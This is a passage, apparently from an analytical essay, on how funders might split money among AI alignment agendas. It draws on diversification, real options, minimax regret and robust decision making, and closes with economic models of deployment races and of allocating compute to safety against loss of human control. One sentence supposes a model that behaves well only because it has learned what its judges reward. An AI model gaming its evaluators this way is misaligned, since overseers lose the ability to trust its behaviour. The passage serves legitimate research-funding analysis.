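| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

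Building two prototypes at once is cheaper and faster than building one, because the second often saves the Air Force from developing a bad design. Building the two in sequence is even cheaper but slower. Two at once is the better choice if a month's delay costs more than about $500,000, and three at once is the best strategy if it costs $1 million.

The example supports parallel work on alignment if very capable AI may arrive soon, since a method that comes too late is worth little. But it makes parallel work look better by assuming that the prototypes' results are independent and that a test reliably shows which designs are good. No comparable test exists for a whole alignment agenda.

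A funder can also combine the two approaches. Scherer considers experiments that each have a 1% chance of success, where a success brings yearly benefits worth 25 times the cost of one experiment. If all the work has to happen in one year, running 108 experiments is most profitable and gives a 66% chance of success. A two-year plan allows up to 174 experiments but stops after the first year if one has worked. It has an 83% chance of success and a higher expected profit, though it takes 1.4 years on average.

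Early rankings proved unreliable in the US atomic bomb programme. According to Scherer, officials initially backed five ways of producing the fissile material, each expected to cost about $100 million. The ranking of the five by perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the programme's advisers considered centrifuges one of the best options, but centrifuges proved unworkable at the time, and officials cancelled the production plant less than a year later. If officials had backed only centrifuges, they would have had to start again in the middle of the war.

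### Operation Warp Speed

The US government used the same strategy in May 2020, when it launched Operation Warp Speed to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, write that such a project would normally be expected to have a 7% chance of success and take ten years. They call one successful vaccine a "must have" and further successes "nice to have", which is close to the assumption that one success is enough.

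General Gustave Perna (2021), chief operating officer of Operation Warp Speed, told the Senate in *Federal Coronavirus 2019 Response* that the operation planned to support two vaccines on each of four platforms, which are technologies that developers can adapt to different diseases. One platform used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making part of the virus. The others used a virus that cannot multiply, a weakened virus that can, or a purified protein. The government diversified only among candidates that met a common standard, which required promising early data, a quick route into large trials, and a manufacturing process that could produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

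Moncef Slaoui, the operation's chief adviser, said in the Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020) that the aim was to hedge against failure, delay and "poor execution". Several platforms protect against a technology that doesn't work, while two companies on each platform protect against mistakes by one of them. An alignment funder could similarly support two teams within an agenda, but that wouldn't protect it if the agenda's central assumption were false.

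The government backed six vaccines on three platforms. *COVID-19 Vaccine in Pregnant and Lactating Women* lists two that used messenger RNA, two that used viral vectors and two that used proteins. US regulators cleared four of the six. D'Souza and colleagues explain that a portfolio approach can mean choosing a candidate that is less likely to succeed because it is also less likely to fail along with the others. They suggest that messenger RNA could count as a long shot, since no approved vaccine had used it before. They cite a total cost of $18 billion and an estimate that each day vaccines arrived sooner avoided $26 billion of harm.

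Four of the six candidates succeeded, so a less varied selection would probably have produced a vaccine too. The operation is therefore better evidence that funders can afford to back many candidates when the stakes are high than that variety led to the success. If no vaccine could have prevented Covid-19, all six candidates would have failed, and no other choice of platforms would have helped.

Another advantage the operation had over alignment research was that the companies agreed on common endpoints for their large trials, so the government could compare the results and see which vaccines worked. A funder might support the right alignment agenda and be unable to tell. That matters because one success is enough only if developers recognise it in time to use it.

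Governments can diversify in ways that companies usually can't. *The Race for COVID-19 Vaccines* notes that even large drug companies lack the resources to invest in many risky platforms, so they commit early to one or a few. AI companies may have a similar reason to prefer alignment methods that suit the systems they already build, which would leave other approaches to governments and philanthropists.

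### Spreading the money too thinly

A diversified fund may end up with many projects that are all too small to succeed. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore make an exception to diversification, saying it is best to pursue only one project if a large one is sufficiently more productive than several small ones.

In the running example, the funder could split the £40 million into four grants of £10 million instead of two of £20 million. If halving a grant halves an agenda's chance of success, the chance that at least one of the four succeeds is about 0.35, compared with 0.428 for full grants to oversight and interpretability. If each agenda needs the full £20 million to achieve anything, the smaller grants would achieve nothing.

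Four half-grants do better only if a half-grant gives an agenda more than about two-thirds of the chance of success that a full grant would, which can happen when returns diminish quickly. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, with no earlier spending, a full grant must be more than eight times the smallest amount that might solve the problem. An agenda that mainly needs a few good theorists might meet this condition, but one that has to run experiments on the largest models probably wouldn't.

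Supporters of diversifying can reply that a funder should stop adding agendas before the grants become too small, and that diversity matters across the whole field, so no single funder has to cover every agenda. Suppose AI companies already paid for oversight and AI feedback, and each agenda had the illustrative chance of success given above. A grant to interpretability would then raise the chance of at least one success from 0.412 to 0.513. That increase is worth just over £20 million, barely enough to cover the cost of the grant. A grant to theory would add less than half as much. A small funder can therefore put all its money into one agenda and still make the field more diverse, provided it knows what others are funding.

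Counting grants doesn't show how diverse a fund is. The Alignment Project's 60 projects could depend on many different assumptions or mostly on the same one.

### Pooled profits and a single success

Financial economists have studied diversified research mostly through drug "megafunds", which would buy stakes in many experimental drugs and pool the profits. Any one drug will probably fail, but the total income from many is easier to predict, so the fund can borrow from cautious investors who would never lend to a single project. Fernandez, Stein and Lo proposed the idea in 2012, and their simulated funds of $5 billion to $15 billion returned an average of 8.9% to 11.4% a year to shareholders, according to *The Health of Nations Fund* (Cho, Singh and colleagues, 2026).

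Cho and colleagues simulate a $12.5 billion fund that invests in eight areas of medicine and four stages of development, and also buys royalties on approved drugs. Over 14.5 years it produces about 25 approved drugs on average and returns 12.0% a year to shareholders. Their example of a working fund, the Global Health Investment Fund, is much smaller. It has $108 million and invests in about a dozen companies, mainly at a late stage of development.

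The original model assumed that drugs succeed or fail in trials independently. Lo and Siah dropped that assumption in *Financing Correlated Drug Development Projects*. Their simulated fund raises $575 million and buys stakes in 23 early-stage drugs for rare diseases. They varied the correlation between the drugs' results from 0 to 0.4 and ran 100,000 simulations for each setting.

| Correlation | Chance that shareholders lose money | Chance of earning over 25% a year | Average total gain, as a multiple of the shareholders' investment |
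|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% | 6.7% | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 19.3% | 14.5% | 3.8 |
| 0.4 | 24.4% | 20.2% | 4.4 |

Correlation makes a loss more likely, but it also raises the average total gain. Lo and Siah attribute this increase to rare cases in which many drugs succeed together and the fund makes very large profits. An alignment funder who needs only one success gains nothing from the additional successes. The megafund results therefore understate how much correlation would hurt such a funder.

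Lo and Siah looked for past estimates of the correlation between drug projects and found none, so they assumed 0.2 for their main results. If drug researchers have not measured these correlations despite decades of trial records, alignment funders will have to rely on judgement. In the running example, the shared condition produces a correlation of 0.41 between oversight and AI feedback, and 0.07 between oversight and interpretability.

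The case for interpretability as the second grant depends on a second success adding little value. Oversight and AI feedback have a 0.168 chance of both succeeding, compared with 0.072 for oversight and interpretability. If a second success is worth more than a sixth of the first, or about £33 million, AI feedback becomes the better second grant again. If it is worth as much as the first, as when profits are pooled, the net values return to the earlier figures of 76 and 60. If safety requires two working methods, AI feedback is much better because it is more likely to succeed alongside oversight.

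Supporters of diversifying can answer that a second success is worth more when it does a different job. Oversight and AI feedback both improve the judgements that developers use to train a model, so one may add little once the other works. Interpretability might detect a model that behaves well only because it has learned what its judges reward. If a success in AI feedback adds £50 million after oversight has succeeded, a success in interpretability must add just over £72 million for interpretability to remain the better second grant.

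## Buy small early stakes in foundational work

In the running example, a full grant of £20 million for foundational theory is worth £4 million less than it costs, and theory does even worse if the funder already supports scalable oversight. Both results assume that the funder pays for everything at once. A funder could instead pay for a small piece of research, look at the result, and then decide whether to pay for the rest. People who favour this approach would take cheap early stakes in foundational work and increase the few that go well.

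The idea comes from finance, where a call option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price before a certain date. The holder buys if the share rises above that price and otherwise lets the option lapse. *Investment Opportunities as Real Options* (Luehrman, 1998) compares this with a company's opportunity to invest, because the company has the right, but no duty, to acquire a new business. Economists call such a right a real option. A pilot grant can create one for a funder, who pays a little now for the chance to fund a full research programme later.

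### Deferring, expanding and abandoning

The option to defer is the right to wait before committing money. For example, a funder could hold back a grant for the theory of debate until experiments show whether human judges can follow the arguments. The option to expand is the right to enlarge a project after good results, and the option to abandon is the right to stop and keep the unspent money. A pilot usually gives the funder the options to expand and to abandon.

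Uncertainty makes an option more valuable because the holder can refuse the bad outcomes. Suppose a share costs 100 today and an option lets its holder buy at 100 next year. If the share is equally likely to end at 90 or 110, the holder gains 10 or nothing, which averages 5. If it is equally likely to end at 50 or 150, the average gain is 25, although the share's average price is still 100. The holder gets this benefit only by learning the outcome before having to pay, so a funder gains nothing from uncertainty that lasts until after the money is spent.

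### A pilot for foundational theory

Suppose that a pilot costing £2 million would reveal whether foundational theory is promising. There is a 0.2 chance that it is, in which case the full programme has a 0.4 chance of success. Otherwise the programme cannot succeed. These figures are illustrative, and they leave theory's overall chance at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, as before. The funder spends the remaining £18 million only if the pilot goes well, so in millions of pounds the plan is worth

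−2 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 200 − 18) = +10.4

Theory is no more likely to succeed than before, but the plan is worth +£10.4 million, while the original grant was worth −£4 million. The whole difference comes from the 0.8 chance of not having to spend the £18 million. The plan still has a 92% chance of ending without a success.

The next table shows how the plan's value depends on what the pilot can reveal. Theory's overall chance of success is 0.08 in every row.

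| What the pilot might show | Value of the plan |
|---|---|
| Nothing new: the chance stays at 0.08 | −2.0 |
| An equal chance of 0.06 or 0.10 | −1.0 |
| A 0.2 chance of 0.40, otherwise zero | +10.4 |
| A 0.1 chance of 0.80, otherwise zero | +12.2 |

A pilot is worth funding if it might reveal a very good programme, even if it will probably find nothing, but not if it could only change the estimate slightly. If a promising result means a 0.4 chance of success, the funder breaks even when about 3% of pilots are promising. This assumes that pilot results are never misleading and arrive in time, and that the funder stops after a bad one.

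The staged plan is still worth funding if the funder already supports oversight and interpretability. There is a 42.8% chance that at least one of those agendas succeeds, in which case a success in theory adds nothing. The expected worth of a success in theory therefore falls from £200 million to 0.572 × £200 million = £114.4 million. At that value, a full grant to theory would lose nearly £11 million, but the staged plan would still gain about £3.6 million.

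Oversight and interpretability together use up the whole £40 million, so adding the theory pilot would require another £2 million now and perhaps £18 million later. A funder with only £40 million could instead pay for oversight, run the pilot and keep £18 million in reserve. This has a net value of £45.6 million, the same as funding oversight and interpretability, but costs £25.6 million on average instead of £40 million. The chance of at least one success is lower, at 0.356 instead of 0.428. With £2 million more, the funder could give interpretability its full grant if the pilot went badly, which would raise the net value to about £50 million.

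Any agenda can gain from being funded in stages if a cheap result might change the decision. After a £2 million pilot, it's worth spending the other £18 million if the chance of success is above 0.09. A pilot for scalable oversight would therefore change the decision only if it lowered the chance of success from 0.30 to below 0.09. In the example, finding that today's methods don't carry over to much stronger systems would lower it that far, but a cheap experiment on today's systems probably can't show whether they do.

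### Two measures of option value

Economists measure the gain from keeping a choice open in two ways. An example from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* shows the difference. A company can spend $1,600 to build a factory that makes one item a year forever, starting immediately. The item sells for $200 this year. Next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773.

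Real option value compares waiting with committing now, so here it is $173. If it is positive, the company should wait.

Quasi-option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. The idea goes back to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on environmental decisions. If the company waited a year but had to commit today to what it would do then, its best plan would be to build, which is worth about $545. Deciding after seeing the price is worth $773, so the quasi-option value is about $227. The real option value is smaller because it also subtracts the cost of delay, which is about $55 here.

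Waiting can therefore be wrong even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the company could sell the first item for $400, building now would be worth $800 and waiting would be a mistake, but the quasi-option value would still be $227.

For the theory pilot, a funder who is free to do nothing should look at the value of the staged plan, which is +10.4. The quasi-option value, 12.4, is only the gain from acting on the pilot's result instead of ignoring it. The real option value, 14.4, is only the difference between the staged plan and committing £20 million at once. That difference is very large for a terrible project, because there is so much to gain by not committing to it.

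If theorists leave for other work because nobody pays them, a funder may also lose the option of paying for a full programme later, however much it is willing to spend. A small grant that keeps a team together might therefore be worth making even if the funder learns very little from it.

### How drug companies have used real options

Real options suit drug development because every trial ends with a decision to continue or stop. In the 1990s Merck used the method to justify investing in a research project. *Real Options Analysis and Strategic Decision Making* uses the case to illustrate the method's problems. The assumptions in standard option formulas can conflict with a company's strategic analysis, so the company may need to build a new model for each decision. This is hard, which may partly explain why the method hasn't spread further. WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology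 and Pharmaceuticals* recommends real options mainly for drugs in early and middle stages, as a complement to the more popular risk-adjusted net present value.

Companies may follow the logic without doing the calculations. *Real Options Reasoning and a New Look at the R&D Investment Strategies* (McGrath and Nerkar, 2004) found that patterns in a large sample of drug companies' patents were consistent with that logic.

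In *Valuation of a Biotechnology Firm*, Kellogg, Charnes and Demirer tested the method against the share price of Agouron Pharmaceuticals, which was developing the HIV drug Viracept and had no product income before 1997. They assumed that a new compound had a 12.9% chance of reaching the market. They also assumed that one approved drug in ten would be a breakthrough, with peak sales of over $1.3 billion a year, and that an average approved drug would peak at about $66 million a year. On these assumptions, a compound at the discovery stage was worth about $805,000.

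Almost all of that value depends on being able to stop. By the study's figures, taking a compound through every stage up to the regulator's decision costs about $31 million in present value, while the expected income from a new compound is about $15 million. A company that had to pay for every stage, regardless of the results, would lose nearly $17 million on each compound.

Kellogg and colleagues valued Agouron as the sum of its projects, once with a decision tree and once with a binomial lattice. A binomial lattice is a standard tool for pricing options that tracks an asset's value as it moves up or down each year. The table shows the results in dollars per share.

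| Date | Decision tree | Binomial lattice | Actual share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1994 | 4.31 | 4.51 | 5.63 |
| October 1994 | 5.70 | 5.87 | 5.63 |
| June 1995 | 7.17 | 8.51 | 11.81 |
| June 1996 | 10.26 | 10.44 | 19.50 |
| December 1996 | 15.05 | 15.45 | 33.88 |

Both methods gave values fairly close to the share price while all the projects were in Phase 1 or earlier, but less than half of it by the time Agouron applied for approval of Viracept. Investors probably expected Viracept to do better than an average drug, and it did, going from the start of Phase 2 to the market in less than two years instead of the eight assumed in the model. With more favourable assumptions about speed, sales and approval, the decision tree came within 20% of the last two prices, but the researchers chose those assumptions after seeing the prices.

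The lattice also included a growth option, the right to develop a second drug after the first. *Real Options Valuation for a Biotechnology Company*, the journal version of the study that Kellogg and Charnes published in 2000, likens developing a first drug to buying a call option on the next. In the earlier version, this option added little value because an average research project was worth little and the company would reach it only if the first drug succeeded. Anyone who values foundational theory mainly for the research it might lead to is likely to face the same problem.

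### Options without a market price

The best-known option formula, Black-Scholes, prices an option on a share without an estimate of how likely the share is to rise. It works because a trader can reproduce the option's payoffs by buying and selling the share, so the option should cost the same as that trading. Nobody can trade a theory of alignment, so it has no market price and no past prices from which to estimate its volatility. A funder who put a guessed volatility into the formula would get an exact figure that meant very little.

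Funders can instead use decision trees with their own probabilities. The pilot calculation above is a tree with a single decision. Analysts can also add some market information to a tree. *Using Binomial Decision Trees to Solve Real-Option Valuation Problems* (Brandão, Dyer and Hahn, 2005) does this with risk-neutral probabilities, which already include the price investors put on risk. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran points out that trees can give the same values as option pricing models.

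The Agouron study suggests that a funder loses little by giving up the financial formulas. Its two methods differed by less than 5% on four of the five dates, while changing the assumptions about Viracept changed the result far more. But the funder still has to estimate probabilities, and splitting the grant into stages doesn't make those estimates more accurate. The 0.2 and 0.4 in the pilot example are as much a matter of opinion as the original 0.08.

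### Options and knowledge in US energy research

The US government has tried both large early commitments and small ones. Congress asked for a review of what the country had gained from two decades of federal research on energy efficiency and fossil fuels, and the result was the National Research Council's *Energy Research at DOE* (2001). The council recognised that research can be useful even when nobody is using its products yet. It therefore sorted benefits into three groups:

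- **Realised benefits** come from finished technologies that companies have adopted or could profitably adopt now.
- **Options benefits** come from finished technologies that don't pay today but might if conditions changed, for example if oil prices rose.
- **Knowledge benefits** are anything else useful that researchers learned, including from projects that failed or were still running.

An option in this sense is a finished technology that is not yet in use, while a pilot buys the right to finish one. Under the rules in the National Academies' *Framework for the Study*, a chapter of the same review, unfinished foundational theory would count as knowledge. A working oversight method that no AI company had yet adopted could count as an option. The rules make it harder to excuse every failure as an option, because the technology must be finished and there must be plausible circumstances in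 which someone would use it.

The table gives some of the fossil fuel programmes and the federal money spent on them between 1978 and 2000, in 1999 dollars.

| Programme | Federal cost | Main result by 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning coal into gas for power stations | $2.3 billion | Option |
| Turning coal directly into liquid fuel | $2.3 billion | Option, if oil prices rose enough |
| Magnetohydrodynamics (electricity from hot, conducting gas) | $1.0 billion | Knowledge; ended in 1994 |
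| Advanced turbines | $315 million | Option and knowledge |
| Cleaning coal before burning it | $292 million | Option, and uses in other industries |

Energy efficiency research cost about $7 billion and brought economic benefits of about $30 billion, mostly from three fairly modest projects on buildings. The National Research Council found that a few "home runs" produced most of the returns and that nobody could have predicted which projects they would be. This is a good argument for holding many small stakes, at least where one big success can make up for many failures.

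Fossil fuel research had a more mixed record. Programmes from 1986 to 2000 cost $4.5 billion and returned $7.4 billion in economic benefits, but those from 1978 to 1986 cost $6.0 billion and returned $3.4 billion. If there were no other benefits, the options and knowledge from the earlier period would have to be worth $2.6 billion to make up the difference. The council thought it impossible to put a dollar figure on all such benefits. Its review therefore supports recording options and knowledge, but doesn't establish that they justified what the government paid.

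Much of the early loss came from trying to turn coal directly into liquid fuel. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, the government wanted a substitute for imported oil quickly, so it went straight from laboratory work to large demonstration plants. It spent about $2.0 billion on them between 1978 and 1982, and industry added more than $1 billion. The plants worked, but fuel from one of the processes cost about $65 a barrel, and oil prices didn't rise as forecasters had expected. From 1983 to 1999 the government spent only $267 million on improving the process. According to the National Academies' *Case Studies for the Fossil Energy Program*, this work roughly halved the cost of the fuel through many small improvements. This comparison makes the later work look somewhat better than it should, since the later researchers could learn from the demonstration plants.

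The National Academies blame the hurry partly on the lack of a steady research programme when the crisis began. An alignment funder who ignored theory until developers suddenly needed it could likewise have plenty of money and no experienced team to give it to. A small pilot could have shown that the fuel was expensive, but it would not have predicted the oil price. Protection against falling oil prices would have required delaying the large plants until the market was clearer.

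The council recommended that project managers set milestones at the start of a development programme and use them to decide whether to continue. It also thought a programme was too conservative if none of its projects failed. But it warned against dividing research money by the "mechanical application" of financial techniques.

### Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 only partly resembles a staged investment in foundational work. Resolution does both theory and experiments, and wants to use AI systems to speed up the theory. According to Resolution, $108 million of the grant is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

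The announced conditions concern Resolution's growth, not whether its science looks promising. Resolution could hire well, use a great deal of computing power and qualify for the extra money even if its theory made no progress. The conditions protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution can't use. In the running example, the pilot's research result decides whether the funder continues. The pilot also takes only a tenth of the total money, while Resolution's first payment is about two-thirds. Coefficient Giving may have other ways to judge the research, and it can decline to renew the grant.

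There are good reasons to start with a large sum. Resolution wants a critical mass of researchers working closely together, and it offers salaries well above those usual at nonprofits and universities. It also thinks that superintelligence could arrive within a few years. If theory needs a team like this to make progress, a £2 million pilot might fail however promising the ideas were. But Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant only six weeks after their first conversation. A funder that can move so fast could approve a second stage quickly, though researchers might be reluctant to leave secure jobs for an organisation with only one year of funding.

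Other funders may make the decision that depends on scientific results. Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown success in both theory and experiments. It thinks much more money may soon reach AI safety through the OpenAI Foundation and after Anthropic goes public. For any new donors, the work funded by Coefficient Giving would serve as a very large pilot.

### The option to delay deploying AI

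AI developers also have an option to defer releasing a general AI system until they know more about whether it is safe. In ordinary real-options theory, a larger possible loss is a reason to wait longer. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, argues that this reasoning fails in a race where a catastrophe would harm everyone.

In the model, two developers compete to deploy a system worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*. The system is aligned with probability π. If it isn't, the resulting catastrophe costs each developer *D*. When the winner takes the whole prize, the expected payoffs are

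first to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

the other developer: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a developer compares going first with going second. Each developer prefers to go first once *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region". Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 1,000. The developers then race to deploy once the system is worth more than 12.5, although deployment has a negative expected payoff until it is worth 262.5. If *D* doubles, the second threshold rises to 512.5 and the first stays the same.

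The result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will deploy anyway with the same risk. If one developer's waiting led the other to wait too, there would be no catastrophe and *D* would matter again. Tan contrasts this model with an earlier one in which developers choose before the race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. Tan's model also compares payoffs only at the moment of deployment, so it doesn't measure the value of being able to wait, which Tan leaves for future research.

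Research funders don't face this pressure. If someone else pays for the full theory programme first, a waiting funder loses nothing and may save £18 million. But the developers' race limits how long funders can wait. Tan assumes that the chance of alignment, π, rises with the time τ spent on safety research before deployment, so that π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how fast the research makes systems safer. A funder probably can't lengthen τ, but good research might raise λ. In the illustration above, raising π from 0.8 to 0.95 would narrow, from 250 to about 53, the range in which developers deploy at an expected loss, even if neither developer waited any longer.

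## Choose what holds up across rival forecasts

In the running example, a funder who already supports scalable oversight should add interpretability if there is a 0.5 chance that today's methods carry over to much stronger systems. If the chance is 0.6, learning from AI feedback is the better addition. Nobody has the evidence to distinguish 0.5 from 0.6, and two well-informed advisers might put the chance at 0.2 and 0.9.

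Averaging the two advisers' estimates gives 0.55, and at that figure the two grants differ in value by less than £1 million. But neither adviser thinks the choice is close. The one who says 0.2 believes interpretability is better by about £20 million, and the one who says 0.9 believes AI feedback is better by about the same amount. Judged by expected value, the grants are almost equally good bets if the advisers deserve equal weight, but a funder facing deep uncertainty has no good way to decide how much weight each deserves.

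Specialists in deep uncertainty would look for a choice that does tolerably well whichever adviser is right. People who will never agree on a forecast may still agree on what to do. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that relying on predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems like climate change.

### Minimax regret

Regret measures how far a choice falls short of the best one in hindsight. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) defines it for each possible state of the world. If *w*(*c*, *s*) is the worth of choice *c* in state *s*, then

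regret of *c* in *s* = (highest *w* that any available choice achieves in *s*) − *w*(*c*, *s*)

Minimax regret picks the choice whose largest regret is smallest. It doesn't need the probability of any state.

The running example has two states, because today's methods either carry over or they don't. The funder can afford two agendas, which gives six possible pairs. Each pair costs £40 million, so the funder only needs to compare their chances of at least one success.

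If the methods carry over, the best pair is oversight and AI feedback, with a chance of 0.824, as before. The pair of oversight and interpretability has a chance of 0.696, so its regret is 0.824 − 0.696 = 0.128.

If the methods don't carry over, the best pair is interpretability and theory, with a chance of 1 − 0.84 × 0.92 = 0.227. Oversight and interpretability have a chance of 0.160, so their regret is 0.067. Oversight and AI feedback have no chance, so their regret is 0.227.

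| Pair | Chance if methods carry over | Chance if they do not | Regret if they carry over | Regret if they do not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and interpretability | 0.696 | 0.160 | 0.128 | 0.067 | 0.128 |
| AI feedback and interpretability | 0.666 | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.067 | 0.158 |
| Oversight and theory | 0.632 | 0.080 | 0.192 | 0.147 | 0.192 |
| Oversight and AI feedback | 0.824 | 0 | 0 | 0.227 | 0.227 |
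| AI feedback and theory | 0.595 | 0.080 | 0.229 | 0.147 | 0.229 |
| Interpretability and theory | 0.301 | 0.227 | 0.523 | 0 | 0.523 |

A funder using minimax regret would therefore choose oversight and interpretability. If a success is worth £200 million, this pair falls short of the best choice by at most about £26 million, compared with £45 million for oversight and AI feedback. It still has the smallest maximum shortfall if the funder may also support a single agenda, or none, and keep the rest of the money.

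A funder who maximises expected value would need the chance that the methods carry over, *q*. Oversight and AI feedback are better than oversight and interpretability when

0.824*q* > 0.696*q* + 0.160(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above 0.160/0.288, or about 0.56. Interpretability and theory are the best pair if *q* is below about 0.15.

Minimax regret is easily confused with maximin, which selects the option with the best worst result. Maximin leads to interpretability and theory, since their chance never falls below 0.227. But if today's methods carry over, that pair has only a 0.301 chance, when the funder could have had 0.824. Minimax regret, unlike maximin, takes this gap of 0.523 into account.

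Minimax regret doesn't require the funder to guess how likely each state is, but the chances in the table still come from somebody's opinion of how each agenda would do in each state. If interpretability had less than about a 0.05 chance when today's methods don't carry over, instead of 0.16, minimax regret would pick oversight and AI feedback.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a longer procedure for finding choices that hold up, developed at the RAND Corporation. Analysts use a computer model to test proposed plans against a great many possible futures. They look for the conditions that make each plan fail, and leave the question of how likely those conditions are until the end. The running example is simple enough to work through by hand:

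1. **Frame the decision.** The people involved agree on their goals, the available options, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them. Suppose the goal is to stay within 0.05 of the best pair's chance of success.
2. **Test every option in many futures.** Here that means calculating each pair's result for every value of *q* from 0 to 1.
3. **Find out when each option fails.** Oversight and AI feedback miss the goal if *q* is below about 0.38. Oversight and interpretability miss it if *q* is above about 0.73 or below 0.04.
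4. **Compare the trade-offs.** Both pairs are acceptable between 0.38 and 0.73, so the funder no longer needs an exact forecast. It has to judge whether a value below that range is a more serious possibility than one above it.
5. **Design a better option and test it again.** The funder could pay for oversight now and hold back the other £20 million until researchers know whether today's methods carry over. It would then choose AI feedback if they do and interpretability if they don't.

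The last plan has a largest regret of 0.067, about half that of the best fixed pair. But it depends on the answer arriving before the second grant has to start. Analysts who use the method therefore try to decide in advance which signs to watch for. An alignment funder might track whether an oversight method that worked on one generation of models still works on the next.

### Energy research with three conflicting surveys

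In *Robust Portfolio Decision Analysis*, Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020) studied a government that funds energy research and wants to limit global warming to about 2°C as cheaply as possible. It can support solar panels, nuclear fission, carbon capture, electricity from biomass and liquid biofuels. Each of these five technologies gets a low, middle or high budget, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios.

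Three teams, at the University of Massachusetts (UMass), Harvard and the Italian research institute FEEM, had separately asked experts how research spending would affect the cost and performance of these technologies. The teams used different methods and produced different forecasts.

Baker and colleagues drew 1,000 possible combinations of future costs and efficiencies. They ran each one through a model of the energy system, the economy and the climate to estimate the cost of meeting the target. Then they reweighted the 1,000 results to match each team's forecast for each portfolio, which gave every portfolio three expected costs, one for each team. The totals include the research budget multiplied by four, on the theory that a dollar of research may cost society more than a dollar.

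The next step was to discard dominated portfolios. One portfolio dominates another if it is at least as good on every team's forecast and better on at least one. This step doesn't require deciding which team to trust, because a dominated portfolio can't do better than the one that dominates it on any weighted average of the forecasts. Only 13 of the 243 portfolios remained.

The table shows four of them, with expected costs in trillions of dollars. The regrets follow from the costs.

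| Portfolio | Harvard forecast | FEEM forecast | UMass forecast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the UMass forecast | 22.7 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 2.7 |
| Best if the teams have equal weight | 21.8 | 24.4 | 15.2 | 1.7 |
| Smallest largest regret | 21.5 | 24.2 | 16.2 | 1.4 |
| Best on the Harvard and FEEM forecasts | 21.3 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 4.9 |

The minimax-regret portfolio has high budgets for both uses of biomass and middle budgets for everything else. It isn't the best on any team's forecast. The portfolio in the last row is also the maximin choice, because its highest cost, 22.7, is lower than any other portfolio's. But it ranks among the three worst of the 13 for half of the possible weightings of the teams.

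All 13 surviving portfolios have a high budget for electricity from biomass and at least a middle budget for nuclear fission. A government could therefore approve both without first settling the experts' dispute. The teams' forecasts differed most over solar panels and biofuels, so Baker and colleagues suggest more studies of those two.

Investments that appear in every surviving portfolio stay there if the government later rules out one of the forecasts. But a new forecast can remove them, and if experts disagree enough, no investment will appear in every portfolio. The results also depend on one climate target and one cost model. *Identifying low-carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust* (Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, 2023) later added disagreement about the effects of climate change.

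In the running example, the same test discards three of the six pairs: AI feedback with interpretability, oversight with theory, and AI feedback with theory. The pair of oversight and interpretability dominates all three. No agenda appears in every surviving pair, so the funder has no grant that every forecast supports. But if all the advisers agree that *q* is at least 0.15, the pair of interpretability and theory drops out too. Oversight is then in both remaining pairs, and the funder can approve it while the argument about the second grant continues.

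Energy researchers could use a model to turn their experts' forecasts into the cost of meeting a climate target. Alignment funders have no comparable model, which puts them at a large disadvantage.

### How much computing power to spend on safety

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies minimax regret directly to AI safety. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the 18 months from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top experts. At full speed, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

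Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, if it hasn't happened yet, is

(*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger of spending a month at the current level of capability, and *k* is the danger of each step to a higher one. Both depend on how capable AI already is. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress leaves more time to build up *S*, but it also means more months at each dangerous level.

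A regulator chooses the division of computing power that makes catastrophe least likely. The division may reduce customers' service by no more than a fixed amount, which in the main case is 11.5% of what they would have received during the period, and may delay no milestone by more than a year. Taking computing power from capability research delays better models for everyone, but taking it from customers doesn't change the pace of progress. Under the main case's limit on lost service, the regulator should take computing power only from customers if they can use what capability research frees at the end of the period. If they can't, the regulator should take some from capability research too.

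The model starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an input to a scenario, so none of the resulting probabilities is an estimate of the real risk.

If customers give up enough computing power to raise the safety share to a constant 14.8%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57.7%. The best schedule Gan found spends early and lowers the chance to 51.0% for the same total loss to customers. More than a third of all computing power goes to safety at the start, and the share is back to 5% halfway up the capability scale. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25% instead, the constant share lowers it to 16.3% and the early schedule to 13.8%.

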